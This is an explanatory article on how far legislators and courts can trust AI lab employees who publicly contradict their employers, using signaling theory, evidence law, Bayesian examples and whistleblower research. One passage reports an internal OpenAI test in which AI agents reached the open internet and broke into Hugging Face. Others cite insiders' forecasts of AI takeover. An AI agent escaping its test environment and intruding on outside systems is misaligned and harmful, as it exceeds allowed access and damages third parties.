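# AI lab employees who break with their employers before legislators and courts

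## Who the dissenting insiders are and who hears them

Since 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have publicly contradicted their labs about safety, security and regulation. They have signed open letters, testified to legislators, filed briefs with judges and given evidence at trial. Many come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and others from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A dissenting insider is a current or former employee of a frontier lab who publicly contradicts its official position, which is what executives, lobbyists, lawyers and spokespeople say on its behalf.

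OpenAI's chief executive and a former employee gave the same US Senate subcommittee very different accounts of the company's security. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls" and had built safeguards against anyone copying its models out. William Saunders, who had resigned in February 2024 after three years at the company, testified on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told the senators that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

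Altman submitted his testimony while Saunders still worked at OpenAI, so both men were describing the same organisation, though possibly at different times, since Saunders gave no dates for the lapses. Strict controls can also still have gaps. But senators who had only Altman's account would have had little reason to ask about gaps.

Some of the senators were inclined to trust the former insiders more than the executives who had testified earlier. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, says that the executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in their optimistic predictions, and that the former insiders had less of one. Whether the former insiders deserved more trust depends partly on money and motive, but also on what the witnesses had been in a position to see and what kind of claim they were making.

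### What an insider can and cannot know

The case for listening to lab employees starts with what their employers keep secret. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), an open letter from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, states that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how large the various risks are. According to the letter, the companies then had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with the public.

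Employees may use a model months before its release, read test results that the company never publishes, and hear about security failures from the colleagues who fix them. They also see the order in which decisions are made. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI often promised customers a shipping date before settling how much safety work to do. An outsider who sees the release date and any safety report that comes with it cannot tell which decision came first.

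Alex Turner's case shows that insiders can disclose events hidden from the public without necessarily knowing the reasons for them. Turner, a researcher, left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that he opposed. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported his testimony to the New York City Council that October. He had sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed before they had finished their evaluation. Without Turner, nobody outside the company would have known that the 25 pages existed, but he could know why Google did not wait only if someone involved in the signing had told him.

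Safety staff may be especially likely to have this kind of blind spot. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified beside Saunders, said that people working on responsible AI are "usually left out of the room" when companies make critical decisions about how to develop the technology. An employee on one team may also know nothing about another team's results, and company lawyers have no reason to explain their litigation strategy to a researcher.

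The effects of a law are even further from a lab employee's daily work, because they depend on how regulators, courts and competitors respond. Some of the 2024 witnesses acknowledged this limit. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said while answering a question about legal liability that she was not an expert in tort law. David Evan Harris could describe how technology lobbyists weaken bills in California, but he had learned much of that after leaving Meta, when he helped draft two bills in the state.

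Former employees' inside knowledge also goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by June 2024. When he testified in New York in October 2026, one of his main examples was an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He based his account on OpenAI's disclosure of the incident. His years at the company may help him interpret it, but he had no firsthand knowledge of the break-in.

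### Current staff, former staff and board members

Current employees have the most recent knowledge and the most to lose by sharing it. The signatures on the Right to Warn letter give a rough measure of that pressure. Five of the thirteen signatories worked at a lab at the time. The four at OpenAI withheld their names, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed openly. Anonymity protects signatories, but it keeps readers from asking what they saw or even which team they worked on.

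Employees who speak openly usually stress that they speak for themselves and not for their employer. Mitchell did so in 2024, though by then she worked at Hugging Face and was criticizing the large technology companies.

Most of the named dissenters are former employees, who can speak with less fear for their jobs. But confidentiality duties still bind them after they leave, and OpenAI for a time had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. Their direct knowledge also ends on their last day. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, testified in New York about a month after he resigned from Anthropic. Saunders testified seven months after he left OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared in New York more than two years after he left.

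When an employee has been dismissed, the audience also has to judge why before it can weigh the employee's claims about the lab. Saunders, Coxon and Turner left voluntarily. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three other researchers allege OpenAI dismissed them on pretexts, to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, while OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

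Board members are not employees, but they are included here because they oversee the whole company. From 2021 until November 2023, Toner sat on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Directors can ask about any part of the business, but they depend heavily on executives for the answers. Hawley reminded Toner that she had earlier said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Confidentiality duties can also seriously limit what directors say. Toner told the senators that she could elaborate only as far as her duties allowed, and the press had already reported several of the incidents she used as examples.

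### The forums and what they demand of a speaker

Dissenting insiders have used five main channels, which differ in whether the speaker is under oath, whether an opponent can cross-examine the speaker, and whether the speaker chose to appear.

| Forum | Under oath? | Cross-examination? | Speaker's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | No | No | Yes |
| Voluntary testimony to a legislature | Often | No, but legislators ask questions | Yes |
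| Subpoenaed testimony to a legislature | Often | No, but legislators ask questions | No |
| Amicus brief | No, unless a sworn statement accompanies it | No | Yes |
| Trial testimony | Yes | Yes, by the other side's lawyer | Not always: a party can compel a witness |

An open letter requires the least of its signatories. They agree on a text, often broad enough for people with different experiences to sign, and nobody can make them answer questions about it. An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" filing, is submitted by people who are not parties to a case but want to inform the judge. Lawyers usually write it, and the judge often has to give permission before it enters the record. Despite its legal form, it is more like an open letter than testimony.

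A witness who knowingly misstates a fact under oath risks prosecution. The oath matters much more for a factual statement, like the one Saunders made about GPT-4, than for a prediction, because a person can be sincere and still wrong about the future. At the 2024 Senate hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, swore in all four witnesses. Witnesses before the New York City Council may also take an oath. citymeetings.nyc's *Oath Administration for Testimony* (2024) has the wording from an unrelated hearing, where council staff asked three people to affirm that their evidence was true and to "respond honestly to council member questions".

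Questions from legislators are a weak substitute for cross-examination. In 2024, each senator had five minutes per round, and no lawyer for OpenAI, Google or Meta could challenge what the witnesses said. The leading questioners, Blumenthal and Hawley, were not neutral. They had drafted their own framework for regulating AI, and Saunders and Harris praised it in their opening statements. Friendly questioners can still draw out inconvenient answers. Hawley read Toner a passage of Altman's testimony about OpenAI's safety testing and asked whether it was accurate. She answered that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real question was "how much is enough". A company lawyer would have dwelt on her concession that the description could be accurate.

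At trial, a lawyer can cross-examine the witness, often using internal documents. The rules of evidence also limit ordinary witnesses to what they know personally, and the judge keeps them to the issues in the case. Trial testimony therefore covers less ground than a Senate statement but is tested more rigorously.

The last test, choice, concerns a selection effect. An audience that hears only from volunteers may get a distorted picture of what lab employees think. A subpoena, a legal order to testify, could in principle correct for this by reaching people who would have stayed quiet. But for the New York hearing of 5 October 2026, the council subpoenaed two people who were already speaking publicly. Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*, reported that Coxon came voluntarily while Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena. Kokotajlo had signed the Right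 to Warn letter two years before, and Turner had published an essay in July about his reasons for leaving.

More companies agreed to take part under the threat of subpoena than by invitation alone. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited five AI companies. Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic declined at first, and they and OpenAI agreed only after Menin had authorised subpoenas. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, did not reply and stayed away even after receiving a subpoena, leaving Menin to seek enforcement from a state court.

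### Observation, forecast and policy claims

A single piece of testimony usually contains statements of quite different kinds, and inside experience supports some of them far better than others.

An observation claim is a statement about something the speaker saw or was told inside the company, such as Saunders's account of the security gaps. Access records could confirm or refute his account, and so could the hundreds of engineers who, he said, could also have exploited the gaps. Such a claim is worth hearing because the speaker worked at the lab, though a second-hand report deserves less weight than something the speaker witnessed.

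A forecast claim concerns future capabilities or risks. Saunders told the senators it was "plausible" that someone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If no one has built AGI by September 2027, three years after the hearing, that would not quite refute him, because a plausible event may not happen. Inside knowledge informs a forecast like this but does not settle it, and people with comparable experience disagree. In New York, Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, while Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. They may not have been describing exactly the same event, but the gap is wide enough to show that people who have worked at frontier labs can reach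 different estimates.

A policy claim is a statement about which law or court ruling would be best. Saunders asked Congress to require third-party testing both before and after a company deploys a system. His time at OpenAI helps him judge whether the company's own testing was rigorous enough, but it helps him much less in judging who should do the outside testing, what it would cost and whether the benefit would justify the expense. Those questions require knowledge from outside the lab and a value judgement on which a researcher has no special authority.

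Speakers rarely distinguish between the three. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. That is largely an observation that other employees could confirm. His warning about losing control is a forecast. A listener convinced by the observation may also believe the forecast, even though it needs its own evidence.

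Company statements also divide into observations and forecasts. Altman's sentence about strict security controls was an observation, and records could test it just as they could test Saunders's reply. In New York, policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were more reticent about forecasts than their former colleagues and could not put a number on the worst-case risk.

### Main episodes, 2024 to 2026

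- May 2024: The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements become public.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former lab employees publish the Right to Warn letter.
- August and September 2024: Current and former lab staff write to California officials in support of SB 1047, a state AI safety bill.
- 17 September 2024: Saunders, Toner, Mitchell and Harris testify to the Senate subcommittee.
- April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees offer an amicus brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.
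- Spring 2026: Former OpenAI insiders give evidence at the trial of that lawsuit.
- July 2026: Turner publishes his reasons for leaving Google DeepMind.
- July 2026: Employees of several AI companies sign an open letter to the US government on pacing AI development.
- September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning.
- 5 October 2026: Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner testify to the New York City Council.
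- October 2026: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang publicly dispute OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them.

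## Why breaking with an employer could make an insider more credible

Hawley relied on an argument about incentives when he preferred the former insiders to the executives. A frontier lab benefits when lawmakers, customers and investors believe its systems are safe, whether or not they are. A listener should therefore expect reassurance from the lab either way and learn little from it. An employee who contradicts the lab may lose money, work or friends, and few people would accept such losses for a claim they thought false. The employee is therefore probably sincere, and on this argument the listener should believe the employee over the company.

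Work in economics, law and philosophy supports most of these steps. The weak one is the last, because sincere people can be wrong.

### Company reassurance as cheap talk

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to show that such messages can still be informative. Sally knows her own ability and her employer does not. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would not enjoy the demanding job unless she were good at it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

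A message is less credible if the speaker would want the listener to believe it even if it were false. A lab that assures a legislature its models are safe is in much the same position as a job applicant who wants the better-paid job whether or not she is qualified.

The comparison is not exact, because a lab also suffers if lawmakers ignore a real danger and an accident follows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models speakers whose interests only partly match the listener's. In the model, such a speaker reports only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

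A simple version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why reassurance can cover quite serious problems. Suppose the severity of a safety problem is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lab wants lawmakers to act as if it were 0.1 lower than it is. The lab can credibly tell them, at most, whether the severity is below or above 0.7. Lawmakers who hear "minor" assume 0.35, the middle of the lower range, and lawmakers who hear "serious" assume 0.85, the middle of the upper range. A lab with a problem of 0.6 wants them to assume 0.5, so it says "minor", because 0.35 is closer to 0.5 than 0.85 is. If the lab wanted lawmakers to underestimate the problem by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing from what it said.

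Companies do risk a penalty for lying in some statements, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models, in which lying carries no penalty, with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Formal testimony falls somewhere between the two, since a witness can lie but takes a legal risk by doing so. A company can reduce that risk by being vague. Altman's phrase "strict internal security controls" committed OpenAI to much less than a statement that no engineer could copy GPT-4 without setting off an alarm would have. Listeners can learn something from the specific claims a company could have made but did not.

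### When a loss shows that a speaker means it

If words alone are uninformative, a listener can look for an act that an insincere person would not have chosen. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such acts are informative. In its example, an employer cannot tell productive workers, who are worth 2 to the business, from less productive workers, who are worth 1. Each unit of education costs a productive worker one half and a less productive worker 1.

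Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who gets the education keeps 1.25 after paying for it, which is more than the wage of 1 without it. A less productive worker would keep only 0.5, and so does not get the education. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, and any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also work.

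Education is informative here because it costs productive workers less. If it cost everyone the same, more and less productive workers would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence's costs include time and psychological strain as well as money.

Forfeiting a million dollars of vested equity (shares an employee has already earned) costs a liar as much as it costs someone who believes what they are saying, so the loss alone doesn't show that a lab employee is sincere. Either one may gain press attention, a job at a rival or an advocacy group, or standing among people who already agree, but only the believer may also prevent harm and have a clear conscience.

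An insider who speaks out expects a loss c and a personal reward r, and one who believes the warning also places an extra value v on giving it. A liar speaks if r is greater than c, and a believer speaks if r + v is greater than c. Speaking out therefore distinguishes believers from liars only when c is more than r but less than r + v. If the reward outweighs the loss, people may speak without believing what they say. If the loss is larger than r + v, even believers keep quiet, so a legislator can't treat their silence as reassuring. Harsh exit agreements can thus make the few warnings that people still give more believable while suppressing many others.

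A loss is evidence of a speaker's sincerity only if the speaker expected it when deciding to speak. A former employee with a secure new job and no shares at stake may risk very little. Someone a lab has already dismissed can no longer lose that job, and may want vindication. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about whether the researchers lost their jobs because of their warnings. The four OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously risked less than a named colleague would have, so their signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity, though they may still have feared that the company would identify them.

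Spence also says that job applicants appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals, whereas more prominent participants can. This favours companies, because most employees break with a lab publicly only once, while a lab deals with the same legislators year after year and has something to lose if they catch it in a lie. The lab therefore has a reason to be truthful, but mainly where legislators are likely to discover a lie.

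### Statements against interest in court

American evidence law treats some statements as more credible because they harm the speaker. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for a statement against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The rule does not govern open letters or legislative hearings, and a former employee who testifies at trial in person does not need it. But its history shows which kinds of loss lawmakers have considered good evidence of sincerity.

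The original proposal for the federal hearsay exception for statements against interest also covered statements that exposed the speaker to "hatred, ridicule, or disgrace". Congress removed that category because it doubted that such statements were reliable enough, according to the drafting notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. New Jersey courts apply a broader rule that also counts harm to a person's "social interest". An employee who risks equity therefore fits the idea behind the federal rule better than one who risks only friendships at work, though losing friends may hurt just as much.

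In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court limited how far a damaging admission can support the statements around it. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who confessed to transporting the drugs but said they belonged to Williamson. Harris later refused to testify, and the trial judge let a federal agent repeat his confession. The Supreme Court ruled that judges must examine each statement within a confession separately, observing that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Admitting that he knew about the cocaine hurt Harris, but blaming Williamson might have earned him a shorter sentence.

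Most testimony from dissenting insiders accuses other people. Their willingness to risk a penalty is evidence that they sincerely wanted to speak, but not that every accusation is accurate. An employee who breaks a non-disparagement agreement, for example, may face the same penalty for one accurate criticism as for that criticism plus nine exaggerated ones. A listener has more reason to trust the parts that damage the speaker or weaken the speaker's own case. An engineer's admission of having approved a release without reading the test results would be one example. Another is Toner's concession to Hawley that Altman's description of OpenAI's safety testing could be accurate.

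Companies can also make statements against interest. OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face embarrassed the company, which is a good reason to believe the break-in happened. That reason would be weaker if OpenAI expected Hugging Face to reveal the incident anyway. The embarrassment would also not be a reason to believe any assurance that the company had since fixed the problem.

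A damaging admission is not always enough for a court. If someone in a criminal case offers a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution, the judge must also look for evidence that supports or undermines it. Under the committee note to the amended Federal Rules of Evidence, judges should consider the statement's timing, its spontaneity and the speaker's likely motives, along with independent evidence such as whether the person was near the crime.

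### Sincerity and accuracy

Courts look for other evidence partly because a sincere speaker can be mistaken. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. In one example, a driver sitting in a parked car with closed eyes hears someone describe the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he looks and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions would be no more accurate if the speaker were honest, or had even paid to stand there.

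Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. If a listener knows that one of two experts is biased, sees no sign of bias in the other and has nothing else to go on, they should trust the second expert more. This supports Hawley's reasoning. But a bias can make opinions less accurate "even if sincere". For example, an executive with a large shareholding may honestly come to believe that the company's products are safe.

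A dissenter can also be sincere but biased. Ideology, a grievance against a manager or a circle of worried friends may lead an employee to overestimate a danger. People are willing to give up more for a belief they hold strongly, whether or not the evidence supports it. Spence notes that a signal may indicate ability for one type of job but not for another. Similarly, giving up equity can show that a researcher is deeply worried, but not that the researcher is good at estimating risk.

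### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers can show how much a listener should change their mind after hearing from a dissenter. Suppose lawmakers think there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious safety problem, and 200 employees are informed enough to know. Each of them has a 10% chance of speaking out if the problem exists and a 1% chance if it does not. The 1% covers both employees who lie and those who are mistaken.

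Imagine first that the lawmakers pick one of these employees before they know anyone's views, and that this employee then speaks out. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance of a serious problem becomes

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.028, or about 71%.

One voice has had a large effect, because an employee is ten times more likely to speak if the problem is real.

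Sincerity accounts for only part of this. Suppose honest mistakes make up 0.8 percentage points of the 1% and lies make up 0.2. If the sacrifice involved in speaking deterred every liar and no one else, the chance would rise only from 71% to 76%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns honest mistakes, which the sacrifice does not correct.

Lawmakers usually learn that some employee has come forward, rather than picking one in advance. If there is no serious problem and each of 200 informed employees has a 1% chance of speaking out, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With a serious problem, it is almost 100%. Because these probabilities are so close, learning that a dissenter exists raises the chance of a serious problem only from 20% to about 22%.

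The lab's denial is similarly weak evidence. Suppose the lab would deny the problem 95% of the time if it exists and always if it does not. A denial would then lower the chance that the problem exists only from about 20% to about 19%.

| What the lawmakers learn | Probability if there is a problem | Probability if there is none | Resulting chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee picked in advance speaks out | 10% | 1% | 71% |
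| At least one of 200 employees speaks out | Almost 100% | 87% | 22% |
| The company denies the problem | 95% | 100% | 19% |

Under these assumptions, a lab's failure to deny a problem would prove that the problem exists, because a lab without a problem always denies having one. But real companies sometimes stay silent for other reasons, such as legal advice during a lawsuit.

Lawmakers would learn far more by counting the dissenters. On average, 20 of the 200 employees would speak out if there were a serious problem, and 2 if there were not. If the employees decide independently, the chance of a problem would be about 3% with exactly 7 dissenters, 22% with 8, 76% with 9 and 97% with 10. With 2, it would be below one in a million. Hearing from only a few dissenters could therefore be reassuring, if lawmakers knew that nearly everyone else had the same information and was free to speak.

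Lawmakers seldom know how likely employees are to speak out. Suppose that a strict contract makes every employee ten times less likely to speak, so that each has a 1% chance of speaking if there is a problem and a 0.1% chance if there isn't. Lawmakers should then expect two of 200 employees to speak if the problem is real, and hearing from exactly two raises the chance of a problem to about 81%. To interpret a count of dissenters, a listener needs to know how many people could have spoken and how hard it was to do so.

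Counting speakers also misleads when they influence one another. Suppose the lawmakers pick two employees in advance, Ana and Ben, and both speak out. If they decided independently, the chance that there is a problem rises to 96%. If Ben is instead a loyal friend who would join Ana 80% of the time whether or not the problem existed, his support adds no evidence, and the chance stays at the 71% justified by Ana's word alone.

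Goldman proves the general point. The strength of two people's agreement is the strength of the first person's opinion multiplied by this ratio:

P(Ben agrees, given that Ana believes it and it is true) / P(Ben agrees, given that Ana believes it and it is false)

If Ben is equally likely to join Ana whether she is right or wrong, the ratio is 1. It can exceed 1 even if he learned of the problem from her, as long as he checked her reasons and would sometimes have rejected them. If he would join her 60% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong, the ratio is 3 and the chance of a problem rises to 88%. An open letter whose signatories examined different evidence therefore deserves more weight than one with as many signatories who trusted the same colleague. Goldman adds that a whole research community may share a bias, which outsiders will find hard to detect because its members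 confirm one another's views.

### How the argument applies to each kind of claim

The argument that breaking with an employer makes an insider more credible is strongest when the insider witnessed the event, describes it specifically and would face serious consequences if records proved the description false. Honest mistakes are also less likely under these conditions. Saunders, an engineer who worked with OpenAI's systems for three years, was well placed to know whether he could get past the access controls, though he could have misjudged whether a hidden alarm would have caught someone stealing GPT-4.

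Specific observations also reduce the problem of hearing only from volunteers. In the invented example, each of the 200 employees had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, so at least one was likely to speak out even without a problem. Very few people would invent a detailed story that the company's access logs could disprove. If the chance of that were 1 in 10,000 for each employee and the other numbers stayed the same, hearing from any one of them would raise the chance of a problem from 20% to about 93%. If investigators then obtained the logs, the number of colleagues who had kept quiet would hardly matter.

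When someone makes a forecast at personal risk, the risk mainly shows that they take the forecast seriously. When Coxon resigned and warned that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, his resignation was evidence that he meant it, but much weaker evidence that his estimate was right. Employees' estimates vary, and those with the most alarming ones have the most reason to leave and speak out, so an audience may hear mainly from the more pessimistic employees. Executives' forecasts may be skewed the other way, since someone who expected a catastrophe would be less likely to want to run a lab.

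Past forecasts are a better test of an insider's credibility. Goldman points out that a layperson in 2000 could not check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day could. Until lawmakers can check an insider's forecast about losing control of AI, they can check what the same person predicted about the next year's models, though someone who makes accurate short-range predictions may not be able to predict an unprecedented event.

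Personal sacrifice is weakest as evidence for policy claims, because it shows how much someone wants a law but not whether the law would work. Some former employees may also gain from the policies they recommend, for example if they now work for an organisation that would carry out legally required tests. A listener can instead compare arguments, as Goldman suggests, and see whether one side answers objections that the other cannot. Quick, polished answers are a poor guide, because experienced debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. A lab may know more than a former researcher about what it would cost to comply with Saunders's proposal for outside testing, but the lab also gains if lawmakers overestimate that cost.

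## What studies of sources and whistleblowers outside AI have found

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people are more likely to believe speakers who argue against their own interest. Researchers in finance and accounting have studied how often employees expose fraud and what happens to the employees and their companies afterwards. The experiments measure persuasion, and the main fraud studies start from misconduct that is already known, so neither directly measures how often people who break with their employers are right.

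### Experiments on speakers who argue against their own interest

In an experiment that Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published in 1966, participants read a criminal's views on how much power courts and prosecutors should have. He changed few minds when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him. He was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly. Readers could see that he had nothing to gain from stricter courts, though he had no special knowledge of whether they would reduce crime.

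In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed that listeners who know what pressures a speaker is under expect the speaker to give in to them. Listeners may therefore discount an expert witness paid by one side's lawyer, an example from Lumen Learning's psychology textbook. If the speaker instead says something the audience does not want to hear, the pressure cannot explain the message, so listeners look for another reason, such as that the speaker believes it or that it is true.

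Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two biases that a listener might suspect in a speaker. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the facts but will not state them honestly, while one with a knowledge bias has a distorted view of them. An employee's defiance of a lab's lawyers is evidence against a reporting bias but not against a knowledge bias.

In these experiments, a speaker's credibility depends on the interest the audience thinks the speaker has. An executive who asks Congress for regulation can gain credibility in the same way as the criminal, even if the rules would hurt smaller rivals more. A former lab employee may also seem to be arguing against their own interest long after taking a job that rewards the criticism.

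Distrust of a speaker can wear off, too. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. One article, on atomic submarines, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Readers at first discounted what came from the distrusted sources, but their scepticism faded as they stopped connecting the content with its source. A lawmaker who dismisses a lobbyist's cost estimate at a hearing may remember it as fact when the bill comes to a vote. The same could happen with an alarming prediction from a former employee whom the lawmaker considered bitter.

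None of these researchers set out to test whether the persuasive speakers were right. The criminal who argued for stronger courts would have persuaded just as many people even if stronger courts had no effect on crime.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Field studies address accuracy more directly, because investigators can eventually establish whether a fraud took place. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all reported fraud cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who detected them. Employees detected 17% of the 216 cases, or about 37, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

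A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues put the employees' share slightly higher, at 19%. Industry regulators revealed 16% of the frauds, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of financial markets, only 6%. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before Congress tightened corporate oversight with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards.

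These figures are a good reason to listen to employees. A company's staff exposed more frauds than its auditors did, even though auditors have a legal right to see the accounts. Dyck and colleagues found that access to information made people significantly more likely to become whistleblowers. Such access is also the main argument for hearing from people inside frontier labs.

The sample contains only reported frauds. It omits employees' accusations against honest companies that went nowhere, and frauds that employees knew about but never mentioned. The 17% is the share of known frauds that employees exposed, and it would be the same whether their accusations were nearly always true or usually false.

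### What whistleblowers add to an investigation

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared SEC and Department of Justice enforcement cases that involved a whistleblower with cases that did not. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck's summary of a draft, the sample was 1,133 firms that faced enforcement between 1978 and 2012. At least one whistleblower had complained about 145 of them, or 13%.

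In the published version of their study, Call and colleagues found that whistleblower involvement was associated with higher penalties for firms and employees and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. Regulators also began proceedings sooner. The size of these effects is less certain because the estimates changed between versions of the paper. Compliance Week reported from one draft that whistleblowers raised penalties by 30% and nearly doubled prison sentences. JD Supra reported from another that they brought in more than $16 billion in extra penalties but lengthened the process by ten months on average.

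A whistleblower could plausibly make a case start sooner and last longer. The draft with the ten-month figure suggests that whistleblowers give investigators more allegations to check, rather than information that lets them finish early. Those allegations are useful to an agency with the staff and legal powers to pursue them.

Whistleblowers may not have caused all of the association the study found. Employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for features such as the number of executives involved, but they could not control for everything that makes a fraud serious. They also started from cases that regulators had chosen to pursue, so complaints that led to no enforcement are missing. The 145 firms could have come from 200 complaints or 20,000, so the study doesn't show how reliable a typical complaint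 is.

### Reports that stay inside the company

Most employees who report a problem to their company never appear before a regulator or a legislature. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and online reporting systems.

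Stubben and Welch counted an internal whistleblowing system as more active when more employees used it, their reports contained more information and managers followed up more often, as Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* explains. Firms with more active systems faced fewer significant lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Firms whose employees filed more reports also received fewer and smaller government fines, according to Internal Auditor.

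Many complaints may therefore mean that employees expect managers to act, and an absence of complaints may be a bad sign. Stubben and Welch found less active use of internal reporting systems at firms with weak governance, weak internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings, and at fast-growing firms. Frontier labs have grown very fast. If the pattern holds for them, a lab that tells legislators it has received few internal safety complaints has given them little evidence in its favour.

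The study does not prove that the systems prevent lawsuits, because well-run firms may both encourage reports and get sued less for other reasons. NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018) describes the link between reporting and business performance as a correlation, although the company would profit if customers read it as cause and effect. Fewer lawsuits also do not show that individual reports were accurate. An active system could help a firm even if some reports are mistaken, as long as managers investigate early and discard those before acting on the others.

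### Money, motives and retaliation

Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In their 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected the detection of fraud without increasing frivolous suits. This is some evidence that paying whistleblowers doesn't attract liars, but it covers only accusations made in lawsuits. A lawsuit takes time, usually needs a willing lawyer and can be dismissed, while someone who posts an accusation online faces none of these filters.

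Unlike personal sacrifice, a reward depends on whether the whistleblower is right. The SEC pays a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the sanction that results from the tip, so someone who is sincere but mistaken gets nothing.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases covered 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 features of each case. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. Money played some part in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available. Many had more than one motive.

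Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers by Kesselheim and colleagues, in which integrity, justice and altruism ranked as the top three motives. Those whistleblowers had filed suits that entitled them to 15% to 25% of any money recovered, so people evidently can act from moral conviction even when they stand to gain financially.

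Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the 30 whistleblowers, and 43% to 57% suffered damage to their career prospects. These figures are ranges because the record was unclear in some cases. Four whistleblowers received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40% before they came forward.

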